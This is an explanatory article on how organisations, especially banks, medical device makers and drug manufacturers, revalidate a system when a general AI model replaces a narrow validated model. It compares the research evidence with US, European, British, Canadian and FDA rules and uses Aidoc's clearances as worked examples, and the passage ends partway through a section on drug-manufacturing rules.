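# Revalidating a system when a general AI model replaces a validated task-specific one

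## What changes when a general model takes over a validated task

Banks, hospitals and online shops run many models that each do one routine job, such as sorting customer messages, scoring loan applications or reading one type of scan. A *narrow model* is a model or rule-based system built and validated for one task. A *general model*, also called a foundation model, is usually defined as a model "trained on broad data" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks (quoted in the review *Foundation models for high-energy physics*, 2025). Large language models, which read and write text, are the best-known kind.

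*Validation* is a documented check of whether a model performs as expected for its intended use and what its limits are. The *intended use* is the task, inputs, users and decisions for which the organisation approved the model. *Revalidation* means repeating validation because the model, its use or its surroundings changed. These terms are close to those used in bank supervision. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which succeeded SR 11-7 in 2026, describes validation as evaluating whether models "perform as expected" and assessing their reliability and limitations.

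Organisations now replace narrow models with general ones in systems that otherwise stay the same. The task keeps its name, but much of the old validation file describes a model the system no longer uses.

### Why organisations make the switch

*Building The Intent Engine*, by Zhu, Shu and colleagues, explains in unusual detail why Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, replaced task-specific search systems with a language model. Previously, one model classified each query and a separate system rewrote it, each with its own data pipeline, training and serving. Good labels were scarce. A customer might search for bread and buy bananas, and the purchase then entered the training data as evidence of what "bread" meant. Rare queries such as "red hot chili pepper spice" had too little click history for a model to learn from. The language model eased all of these problems, and by the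 company's own figures, the share of search traffic for which it could offer a rewritten query rose from 50% to over 95%. The replacement was more than a general model, since the engineers also fed it catalogue data and added filters that discard invented answers and answers outside the product taxonomy.

The largest attraction of a general model is probably that it needs no labelled training data for the task. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) point out in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* that it needs only a list of labels and the user's message, which researchers call *zero-shot* use. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared this with a trained classifier. They took CLINC150, a public collection of short requests to a virtual assistant, and split its 150 request types between two imaginary apps. They then trained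 RoBERTa, a small language model often used for classification, on the first app only. It scored 0% on the second app because it had no way to output the new labels. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller general models, scored about 94% on both apps without training on either. It also caught 85.6% of requests that fit none of the 150 types, compared with 58.1% for a RoBERTa trained on the whole collection.

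Not every bank sees a need for a large language model. Bank of America's assistant Erica maps short messages to fixed workflows, and the bank's Gopalkrishnan told American Banker, in *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, that it "intentionally did not go large" because the job did not call for a large language model. NatWest did choose a language model. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built to question customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments and route them to a specialist team. They report a 30.6% increase in classification accuracy on historical cases. But the agent replaced a manual process, so NatWest had no existing classifier whose validation could lapse.

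### What the old validation established, and what carries over

A sound validation of a narrow model establishes a stated use, a known range of inputs, a fixed set of possible outputs, measured error rates and known limits. Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers on language models doing the work of specialised ones and found that "replace" was used for eight different claims. A model that matches its predecessor's accuracy may still differ in cost, speed, calibration (how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right) or behaviour on unfamiliar data.

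**The stated use** carries over best because it describes what the organisation wants, not how the model works. With a general model, though, it becomes a restriction that somebody has to enforce and test. A classifier that sorts messages into queues can do nothing else, whereas a general model in its place can also write a reply, offer advice or follow an instruction in a customer's message. The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa, which gave users dieting advice, is a well-known example of a system going beyond its intended use.

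**The range of inputs** carries over in part. The organisation still knows what messages its customers send, and it can reuse the labelled test messages from the old validation, which are the most valuable material to carry over. It is harder to establish what kinds of input the new model was trained on. Builders of a narrow model can check whether an odd message resembles anything in the training data, but this is usually impossible with a general model from an outside provider. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, note that the training data of every decision model they tested are private. This also makes public benchmarks weaker evidence, since the test questions may have been in a model's training data. Rezaee lists such contamination among the explanations for apparent parity between general and specialised models. A bank's own unpublished messages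 are less likely to have been in the training data.

**The fixed set of outputs** is not guaranteed when a general model replaces a classifier. A conventional classifier has one output slot for each label, and as Rodrigues and Vas put it, their RoBERTa "can physically emit only" the labels it was trained on. A language model writes text, so it can produce a label that is not on the list in its instructions. In *TRACER*'s experiments (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received all 150 CLINC150 labels and a required output format, but it still produced seven labels that were not on the list, including "pause_music". Engineers can restore the guarantee. Šuppa and Kopčan worked mainly with Jev, a general model from the company TypeSafe that takes a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each one, so it cannot choose a label outside the list. This restriction is a new control that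 needs its own test, and it does not ensure that identical requests get the same label. When Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev identical requests twice, 173 of 6,324 labels changed (2.7%), almost all of them in answers where Jev had reported low confidence.

**The measured error rates** no longer apply at all, and a similar overall score on a new test can hide how much they have changed. On the full CLINC150 test, RoBERTa scored 89.1% and Claude Haiku 88.5%, a difference that Rodrigues and Vas found statistically indistinguishable from zero. The test holds 4,500 ordinary requests and 1,000 that fit no category. RoBERTa got 96.0% of the ordinary requests right and Claude Haiku 89.2%, so Claude Haiku gave roughly 306 fewer correct answers on those, but it gave 275 more on the requests that fit no category. For an assistant whose users mostly ask ordinary things, that gain would not make up for the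 loss.

How often a general model matches the old accuracy depends heavily on whether the old model was trained on the task's own labels. Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the predictors in 24 published language-processing papers with Jev and kept each paper's test data and scoring. With written instructions alone, Jev matched or beat the original on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on all 8 test sets where the original method had not been trained on the paper's own labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where it had. A validated in-house classifier has nearly always been trained on its task's own labels, so the result for those 38 is the relevant one. The sample is hand-picked and leans towards hard cases, so the exact shares should not be applied to other tasks, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

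**The known limits** lapse too, because testers found them by studying the old model. An entry such as "unreliable on messages under four words" may be false of the new model, which will have weaknesses that nobody has yet written down. One fairly predictable weakness is failing to follow the house rules that people use when labelling data. A model trained on their labels learns these rules, but the label names do not express them. In one hate-speech collection, annotators used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups and the supremacy of the poster's own group. Jev, working from the name, applied it to 85 test posts, compared with the annotators' 150. Šuppa and Kopčan judged unstated conventions to be the main cause on 18 of the 34 test sets where Jev fell short. Their direct test gave this explanation only modest support. Adding sentences that spelled out the conventions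 raised scores by 2.5 points, while a full search over better questions raised them by 14.4 points. Even so, an organisation that discards its old labelled data along with its old model may lose the only record of what its categories mean.

### Three changes that people call an update

Much of the confusion about revalidation comes from using one word for three different events. An organisation may *retrain* its narrow model on fresh data, make a *version update* from one general model to a newer one, or make a *substitution*, replacing a narrow model with a general one.

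| Old evidence | Retraining | Version update | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Holds | Holds, if the controls on other uses still work | Holds as a statement, but needs new controls |
| Range of inputs | Holds, with a check of the new data | Test messages still usable; unusual inputs in doubt | Test messages still usable; boundary of familiar inputs lost |
| Fixed outputs | Holds unless the labels change | In doubt | Lapses |
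| Error rates | In doubt | In doubt | Lapse |
| Known limits | Mostly hold; recheck | In doubt | Lapse |

Retraining is the least disruptive change, but it can still do harm. In *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems*, Horvitz and colleagues (2020) studied cases that an earlier model got right and its updated version gets wrong. They used the errors caused by randomness in training alone as their baseline. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes such new errors as most likely when developers add new categories.

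A version update puts more in doubt, but the organisation already has instructions, output checks and records built around a general model. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe moving a question-answering product of the software company Verint off Claude 3 Haiku, and they point out that the outgoing model supplies a ready benchmark of acceptable quality. Their format check still eliminated two candidates, both open models from OpenAI, because they could not consistently follow the XML structure the product required. Few developers seem to be this careful. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) collected 5,139 code changes that developers made as providers withdrew general models. Only 4.5% of the accompanying messages mention an evaluation or regression suite, and 93% of the changes prompted by models already shut down only renamed the model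 in the code.

Substitution of a general model for a task-specific one leaves the organisation with its statement of purpose and its old test messages, and researchers have studied this change least. Most published tests cover retraining or version updates. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, show that a newer version can score higher overall and still fail on questions its predecessor answered correctly, but their main analysis covers only successive versions within one model family. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) covers moves between commercial general models. It ran every test item 50 times on each model and found 457 reliable changes, for better or worse, among 2,700 comparisons. *RAGFlip* (2026) is closer to substitution because it studies the replacement of an existing retriever (the component that finds documents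 for a language model to read) with an independently trained one. It notes that earlier work treats compatibility as a goal while training or updating the new model. A customer of an outside provider rarely has that option.

The direct evidence on substitution therefore comes from a few studies, such as those of Šuppa and Kopčan and of Rodrigues and Vas, which use public test sets rather than live systems. Šuppa and Kopčan warn that a match on a paper's test set does not show that a model is safe to deploy in that application. Banking practice is also unsettled. The trade publication Risk.net reports that only two of 13 banks canvassed, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, put large language models through model validation by default.

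### A bank and its message router

In a hypothetical example, a bank uses a narrow classifier to route customer messages to the right team. Most messages are routine, but some report fraud, and a delay with those can cost the customer money. The bank validated the classifier for this use and has relied on it since.

The bank is now considering a general model from an outside provider, which would need no new labelled data when the teams change and might handle oddly worded messages better. The bank's staff run both models on 2,000 held-out labelled messages, which nobody used to train the classifier or to write the general model's instructions.

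| Model | Messages routed correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Existing classifier | 1,880 of 2,000 | 94.0% |
| General model | 1,890 of 2,000 | 94.5% |

The general model routes ten more messages correctly than the classifier, a gain of half a percentage point. A manager at the bank who saw only these totals would probably approve the switch without knowing how many of the general model's 110 errors are fraud reports, or whether the classifier had been sending those same messages to the right team.

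## What bank regulators ask for when a model is replaced

Until April 2026, American bank regulators' guidance on replacing a model was in SR 11-7, a letter on model risk. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank regulator, adopted it in 2017. The agencies have since withdrawn the letter, but it covers replacement more fully than the guidance now in force.

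### SR 11-7 and the three parts of validation

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs may be matters of judgement, but the output has to be a quantity. A classifier that gives each queue a probability fits this definition easily, but a language model that writes "fraud team" fits less well. The regulators were not thinking of language models in 2011, but they did say that more qualitative approaches outside the definition should have "a rigorous control process".

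The regulators built the guidance around *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis of a model by objective, informed people who can find its limitations and get it changed. They thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence, and replacing a model can weaken each of them. The team that wants the general model may also run the comparison. The bank's validators may know credit statistics well but little about language models. If a validator objects late, the bank may already have signed a contract with the provider.

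Validation had three parts. The first, *conceptual soundness*, was a review of how and why the developers built the model, including whether their data represented the bank's customers. This is the hardest part for a general model from an outside provider, because the bank usually cannot see the training data.

*Ongoing monitoring* checked continually that the model still worked as products, customers and markets changed. It included studying overrides, the cases in which staff ignore or reverse the model's output. The Federal Reserve and the OCC said a high override rate was often a sign that a model needed revision. A bank with a message router probably already has this evidence, because a team overrides the router each time it passes a message on to another team.

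*Outcomes analysis* compared the model's outputs with what later happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, in which the bank checks forecasts against outcomes from a period the developers did not use to build the model.

The regulators applied all this to purchased models too. A bank had to ask the vendor for evidence about the product's design, test results and limitations, and for information about the development data, and then validate its own use of the product. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank could rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs slightly and seeing how the output changes) and on benchmarking against other models. It also needed a contingency plan in case the vendor's model became unavailable. Much of this would suit a hosted language model, even though the regulators had credit and pricing models in mind.

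### Testing the old and new models side by side

SR 11-7 explicitly called for banks to validate material changes in a model's structure or technique, and all redevelopment, before putting them into use. Replacing a trained classifier with a general model is a major change of technique.

The Federal Reserve and the OCC also described a test for adjusted models called *parallel outcomes analysis*. The bank has the original and adjusted models forecast the same cases, waits for the real outcomes, and scores both models against them. The regulators wrote that if the adjusted model does not outperform the original, further changes "or even a wholesale redesign" are probably needed before it replaces the original.

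Read literally, that is a demanding standard, because a new model that only matches the old one fails it. A bank might reasonably want a general model that is only as accurate as its classifier if the change means staff no longer have to label thousands of messages whenever the bank's teams change. The 2011 text makes no allowance for that benefit. But the regulators were writing about adjustments to an existing model, and they may not have meant to apply the same standard to every replacement.

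The regulators also did not specify the measure on which the new model must do better. In the hypothetical bank's test, the general model has higher total accuracy. That would be true even if it misclassified some fraud reports that the old model got right, as long as it corrected a larger number of the old model's errors on routine address changes. A manager in a hurry could then claim that the new model had passed. A careful validator could still object, because the guidance elsewhere warns that any single test has weaknesses and recommends using several.

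How well the test works also depends on how soon the bank learns the actual outcomes. The bank knows within days which team dealt with a message sent by a router, but it may wait a year or more to see which borrowers default, and it never learns how rejected applicants would have repaid. Past records therefore cannot fully test a new credit model that would approve different people. For models with long horizons, the regulators recommended early-warning measures that start soon after launch, alongside the slower back-test. Banks can also use shadow running, in which the new model processes live cases in parallel while the old one still decides.

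### What SR 26-2 changed

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC also withdrew several older texts, including its handbook booklet on model risk and its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) narrows the definition of a model. A model must now be "complex", and the definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general, including damage to a bank's reputation. A misrouted fraud report hurts the customer first, and how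 much it costs the bank depends on who bears the loss. Under the new wording, a bank could more easily conclude that its router carries little model risk.

That conclusion matters because the agencies now tie most of the work to *materiality*, which combines exposure and purpose. *Exposure* is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which the bank can often measure, for example by the size of the loan portfolio affected. *Purpose* is what the model is for, with more weight on models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to keep a record of it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. A credit scoring model will usually be material. A message router might well not be, unless one of its queues handles fraud.

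The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's memo, notes that the figure seems to match the OCC's asset limit for community banks. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC had set no threshold, and the FDIC's was $1 billion.

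Validation should still generally come before a model's first use. A general model that replaces a classifier is new to the bank, so this applies to it if it falls within the guidance. The agencies allow exceptions and give "an urgent business need" as their example. A bank that uses a model before validating it should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people affected about them, and consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. SR 11-7 had a similar exception, but its main example was a lack of data, which prevents a bank from validating in time. An urgent business need can instead be a reason the bank would rather not wait, and a provider's deadline for retiring an old product could easily qualify.

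The new text omits several provisions that would help with a replacement. It no longer includes parallel outcomes analysis or the sentence about validating material changes before implementation, although it still lists the frequency and scope of changes among the factors that affect when and how often a bank validates. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the agencies no longer set a yearly minimum for reviewing models or explicitly require contingency plans for vendor models. In 2011 banks were also to keep information on recently retired models in their inventories, but the Federal Reserve now mentions only models in use or under development. A bank would still be wise to keep the file on its old classifier.

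For vendor models, the agencies consider it sound practice for a bank to understand the product's design, development data and performance, and then to monitor whether it stays accurate and fit for purpose. They acknowledge that the bank may not receive the underlying code, data or methodology. When reviewing a model's theory is less practical, they say a bank might assess conceptual soundness by benchmarking the model against others, which is fairly close to comparing a new model with its predecessor.

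All of this is advice, and the agencies state that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization". In a footnote, they add that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore cannot fault a bank merely for skipping a step in the guidance, but could act if the omission was part of a practice that endangered the bank.

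### The footnote on generative AI

Footnote 3 to the definition of a model matters most when one model replaces another. It excludes from the guidance generative AI models, which produce text, images or other content, and agentic AI models, which take actions with some independence. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers traditional statistical models and other kinds of AI models.

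A bank can therefore move a system out of the guidance by changing the technology, while the task, the customers and the possible harm stay the same. The message router could fall on either side of the line:

| How the bank routes a message | Position under SR 26-2 |
|---|---|
| Staff write fixed keyword rules | Outside, as a deterministic rule-based process |
| A classifier trained on the bank's messages scores each queue | Inside, if it is complex enough to count as a model |
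| A general model turns the message into a list of numbers, and a trained classifier uses them to score each queue | Apparently inside, because the system generates no content |
| A general model reads the message and writes the name of a queue | Outside, as generative AI |

The last two rows could involve the same general model. The agencies do not define "generative" in the guidance, and the footnote excludes models by type without mentioning how a bank uses them. For example, Jev, the model that Šuppa and Kopčan tested, returns probabilities that look very much like quantitative estimates, and a bank could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies. Validating is probably sensible for a bank that is unsure, since the comparison takes little work once the bank has labelled messages.

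It would be odd if a bank could escape a burden by choosing a model it understands less well. It is hard to tell how strong that incentive is in practice. The guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, so a bank gains less by avoiding it than it would have under firmer rules. The effect may be greater inside the bank, where many policies use the regulators' definition of a model to decide what goes to the validation team. If the general model falls outside that definition, it may never be sent to the team.

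Banks still have to manage the risks of generative models, even though the footnote excludes those models from the guidance. The agencies wrote that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool, process or system the guidance leaves out. Sullivan & Cromwell read this to mean that generative models remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. So the bank in the example no longer has a common description of adequate testing, but it still has to decide what testing its new router needs, and an examiner may ask how it decided.

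In April the OCC announced that the agencies would issue, "in the near future", a request for information on model risk that would cover generative and agentic AI. In June the Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned, and explained that such requests impose no new rules. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the agencies have issued it.

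### What examiners may look at

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, which introduces a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new official name for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary banking uses such as credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. The OCC explains in a footnote that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance already covers the others.

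The OCC's supervisory framework sets no expectations for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not even expect banks to use it to assess themselves. The framework's sixteen components mostly describe what a bank "may" or "could" do. Still, no federal document is a better guide to what an examiner might ask about a bank's new router.

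Two components of the OCC's framework, as described in Morrison Foerster's law-firm summary *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), deal directly with change. Before deployment, and again after a material change, a bank may document what the system should and should not do, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. At the same two points, the bank may also reassess the risk of each use, including whether a wrong decision is reversible and how much the system does without a person. For a router, this record would show how the models differ. The old classifier's entry under "actions it can take" would be one line long, while the general model's would depend on whether the bank had blocked it from replying to customers.

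The OCC accepts that some established validation principles may be instructive for generative systems, but says a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of the work. The adaptation can reflect how serious the consequences are, how fast the system changes, whether the same input can give different outputs, and how far the bank relies on outside or continuously updated models. This is sensible, since a yearly review does little good if the provider changes the model in between. But adapting the work could mean more testing or less, and the framework leaves that to judgement.

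The monitoring component is more useful to the bank in the example. The OCC suggests watching both average performance and "low-frequency events that could cause material harm". Fraud reports in a stream of routine messages fit that description. A bank that followed this suggestion would count errors on fraud reports separately from other errors, which SR 11-7 did not explicitly recommend.

The framework is also somewhat at odds with the April guidance, which distinguishes systems by technology in footnote 3. In November the OCC wrote that a bank may classify risk by potential consequences, the system's authority, and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. Its example is a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By that reasoning, a router that handles fraud reports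 deserves the same scrutiny whichever technology it uses.

State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group issued questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The material covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). Most state-chartered banks are small, and many fall under the $30 billion line, so the state material may apply to banks that the federal guidance was not aimed at.

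### Rules in Europe, Britain and Canada

The European Union uses numerical thresholds, which the American agencies have avoided, but only for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold. A bank needs its supervisor's permission to use an internal credit model for this purpose. Commission Delegated Regulation 529/2014 sorted later changes to such models into those that need approval first, those the bank must report beforehand, and those it may report afterwards. As adopted in 2014, it required approval if a change lowered the bank's total risk-weighted credit exposures (its loans, adjusted for how risky they are) by at least 1.5%, or lowered those the model covers by at least 15%. A fall of at least 5% in the exposures the model covers required advance notice. Some kinds of change needed approval regardless of their effect on risk-weighted exposures.

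These thresholds protect the capital requirement. A new model could misjudge quite different borrowers from the old one and still leave total exposures almost unchanged, and then only the list of qualitative changes would catch the change. The rules do not apply to a message router, but a bank could follow their practice of deciding in advance how large a change must be before somebody else has to approve it.

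British and Canadian regulators define a model more broadly than SR 11-7 does. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to banks with permission to use internal models for capital. Its principles on governance, development and independent validation are much like those in SR 11-7, but its definition of a model allows qualitative outputs, so a language model that writes the name of a queue would seem to qualify. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published the final version of its guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. It covers insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning methods.

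The same replacement can therefore take a router out of the scope of model guidance in the United States but leave it in scope in the United Kingdom or, from next May, in Canada. A bank that operates in several of these countries and prefers a single policy may gain very little from the American exclusion.

### The dispute over the exclusion

Supporters of the exclusion argue that the old framework, SR 11-7, did not fit generative AI. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, says SR 11-7 assumed a model with defined inputs and a documented method, whose behaviour a bank could understand before launch. Vendors update today's leading models continuously, and staff use them for problems the developers never foresaw. The article calls full validation before deployment "nearly impossible" and says a bank that insists on it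 may go without tools that would make it safer, for instance against cyberattacks. It also stresses that banks' other obligations still apply.

Critics mostly accept that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models. Another opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, agrees that applying it rigidly to these models was slowing careful deployment, but objects that the agencies removed the framework without replacing it. The article recalls that the agencies wrote SR 11-7 after the 2008 financial crisis, in which banks had relied on risk models that nobody had challenged enough, and predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they test and challenge generative models. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) argues that these systems carry risks beyond ordinary model risk and that neither the old guidance nor the new one deals with them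 properly.

The November framework addresses part of the criticism by giving examiners something to work from. Harker (2026) had argued in September, in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, that they already had some usable tools. Others want firmer rules. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) describes state attorneys general urging Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks.

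Much of this argument concerns general models in open-ended use, such as staff assistants, where its supporters have a good point. It is much weaker when a general model replaces a task-specific one. The message router has one task and a short list of correct answers, the bank holds 2,000 labelled messages, and the old classifier is still running. The bank can compare the general model with the classifier on those messages, and repeat the comparison when the provider changes something, without understanding how the general model works inside. Parallel outcomes analysis, which the agencies dropped in April, is probably the part of SR 11-7 that fits this case best.

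## What medical, pharmaceutical and European Union rules require

SR 26-2 lets an American bank decide how much testing a new model needs. A medical device maker has less freedom, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have to agree before the changed product goes on sale. Drug manufacturers approve most changes themselves but have to justify them to inspectors. Under the European Union's AI Act, some companies assess their own systems and others need an outside assessor. All these sets of rules can require new evidence when a general model replaces a narrow one, but none of the rules in force clearly requires anyone to run both models on the same cases.

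### Equivalence to an older device

The FDA regulates software that detects disease in scans as a medical device. Most moderate-risk devices reach the American market through a *510(k)*, a notification in which the maker argues that its product is *substantially equivalent* to a device already legally on sale, called the *predicate*.

The FDA first asks whether the new device and its predicate have the same intended use, then compares their technology. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the maker must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Replacing a narrow model with a general one changes the technology, so the maker's case depends on the second step.

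Federal regulations require a manufacturer that changes its own cleared device to file a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change in intended use. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, a change made only to strengthen cybersecurity or to return a device to its cleared specification generally needs no filing. For other changes, the manufacturer should file if the change creates or alters a risk of significant harm, calls for new safeguards against such harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance.

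Replacing the whole model will nearly always mean answering yes to the question about clinical performance, since every result now comes from a different model. But it is the maker who must file. A hospital that switches from one cleared product to another files nothing, and the FDA does not compare the two on that hospital's patients.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

A maker can avoid repeated filings by submitting an optional *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews together with the device. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan has three parts: a description of each planned change, a *modification protocol* for developing, testing and releasing it, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update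 procedures.

Officials explained how to use a plan in a webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). Suppose a company has a narrow model that flags fractures, and its plan allows retraining on scans from more hospitals. The company now wants to replace that model with a general one. It would work through these steps:

1. It checks whether the plan describes this change. Retraining the existing model is not the same as replacing it, so the replacement probably fails here.
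2. It checks whether it developed and tested the change by the methods in the protocol. Methods for adding scans to a known training set do not fit a model that somebody else trained on other data.
3. It checks whether the new model meets the performance criteria in the plan. It may well do so, but a good score does not make up for failing either of the first two checks.
4. If any check fails, the company goes back to the ordinary questions about software changes. It will usually have to file, because plans are meant only for changes that would otherwise need a submission.

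The company could try to write a plan that covers the replacement in advance. Each FDA review team decides whether a proposed change is suitable, so a specific, well-described switch might be acceptable. But FDA official Jessica Paulsen told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, that changing a device's indications for use (the conditions and patients it is for) would generally not be appropriate, and that some companies "go a little too big". The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, also limits plans to changes within the original intended use (IMDRF (2026)). The consultancy Exponent (2024) read the FDA's 2024 draft for all types of device as ruling out changes that introduce a new risk, and a general model that can write free text might well introduce one.

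A plan also applies only to the version of the device that the FDA authorised with it. If the company significantly changes the device in a way the plan does not cover, it must establish a plan again for the new version. When a later product uses a device with a plan as its predicate, the maker must compare the new product with the version the FDA cleared before any planned changes. Otherwise, a series of small losses could gradually lower the standard.

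Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the FDA added a decision flowchart and worked scenarios. A company replacing its whole model may still find an ordinary filing simpler.

### Aidoc's foundation-model devices

Aidoc, an Israeli company that makes software for prioritising scans, has used the ordinary route several times. On 7 January 2026 the FDA cleared its BriefCase-Triage: CARE Multi-triage CT Body, which flags 11 urgent findings, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and pelvic fracture, in scans of the chest, abdomen and pelvis. The summary published by the FDA (2026) describes it as "foundation model-based". The software alerts specialists to suspicious scans but does not diagnose, and radiologists still read every scan in the normal queue.

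The predicate was Aidoc's own product for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Aidoc argued the intended use was the same because both products help specialists prioritise urgent scans, even though they look for different conditions. It also pointed out that it had fine-tuned both from a locked foundation model, one that does not change in use. The FDA accepted the argument.

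Aidoc tested the software on 1,769 different scans from six American sites, using 280 scans for each finding. Three senior radiologists supplied the correct answers. Sensitivity (the share of scans with a finding that the software flagged) ranged from 94% for obstructive kidney stones to 99.3% for spleen injury. Specificity (the share of scans without the finding that it left unflagged) ranged from 95.7% for abscesses to 99.3% for large bowel obstruction and kidney injury. The area under the curve, which measures how well the software separates scans with a finding from those without it across all thresholds, ranged from 97.4% to 100%. Aidoc had set goals in advance of more than 95% for the area under the curve and 80% for sensitivity and specificity.

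These are strong results, but the summary does not state how often the product raises at least one false alarm on a scan, a rate that would matter a great deal to a hospital replacing a single-finding tool. If errors on the 11 findings were independent, the published specificities would imply at least one false alarm on about a quarter of scans with none of the findings. The real figure is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster on the same difficult scans.

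Aidoc's rib-fracture software, which flags scans with three or more acute fractures, is a closer example of substitution. In late 2024, Aidoc announced that it had chosen this existing product as the first to move to its CARE1 foundation model, and it later described the cleared version as the first device of its type built on a foundation model. FDA records (2024) show that Aidoc had no change control plan and used a Special 510(k), a shorter procedure for changes to a company's own device. The review took 26 days.

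Aidoc appears to have tested both versions on the same 308 scans, since the patient and scanner tables match. Figures for the new version come from a summary published by the FDA, and those for the old one from a copy of its 2023 summary hosted by Innolitics, a medical software firm. The rates work out to these counts:

| Result at the default setting | Old version | Foundation-model version |
|---|---|---|
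| Scans with the fractures that it missed | 2 of 104 (98.1% sensitivity) | 5 of 104 (95.2% sensitivity) |
| Scans without them that it flagged | 14 of 204 (93.1% specificity) | 10 of 204 (95.1% specificity) |

The new version raised fewer false alarms but missed three more scans with fractures. The old version must therefore have caught at least three of the five scans that the new one missed. A difference of three scans is too small to show that the new version is less sensitive in general, and the balance between misses and false alarms also depends on the setting. At a more sensitive setting, the new version missed two scans but flagged 20 without the fractures, compared with the old version's 14 at its default. When both were set to flag 10 such scans, the new version caught 99 of the 104 scans with fractures and the old one caught 92.

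The fixed goals would have allowed a much larger loss of sensitivity. The company needed the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity to exceed 80%, so the new version could have missed up to 12 of the 104 scans, six times as many as the old one, and still passed. The FDA's reviewers could have objected to such a drop, but the stated goals would not have required them to.

The public summaries also make it hard to tell that a foundation model was involved. The rib-fracture summary mentions only "changes in algorithm training process". The aortic dissection summary (FDA, 2025) uses the same words, and the foundation model behind that product is mentioned only in the summary of the product cleared in January 2026. A hospital that relied on these documents could easily have mistaken the replacement of a model for routine retraining.

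### Drug factories and the draft Annex 22

Drug manufacturers use narrow models for jobs such as inspecting vials for cracks. In the EU, these systems come under Annex 11, the part of the good manufacturing practice guide that covers computerised systems. A manufacturer must validate a system for its use and may then change it only "in a controlled manner in accordance with a defined procedure". In practice, its staff record the proposed change, assess the risk to patients and products, decide what to test again, and approve the result before release. Inspectors can later ask to see records of each step. If the company's marketing authorisation describes the inspection method, the medicines regulator may also have to approve the change.

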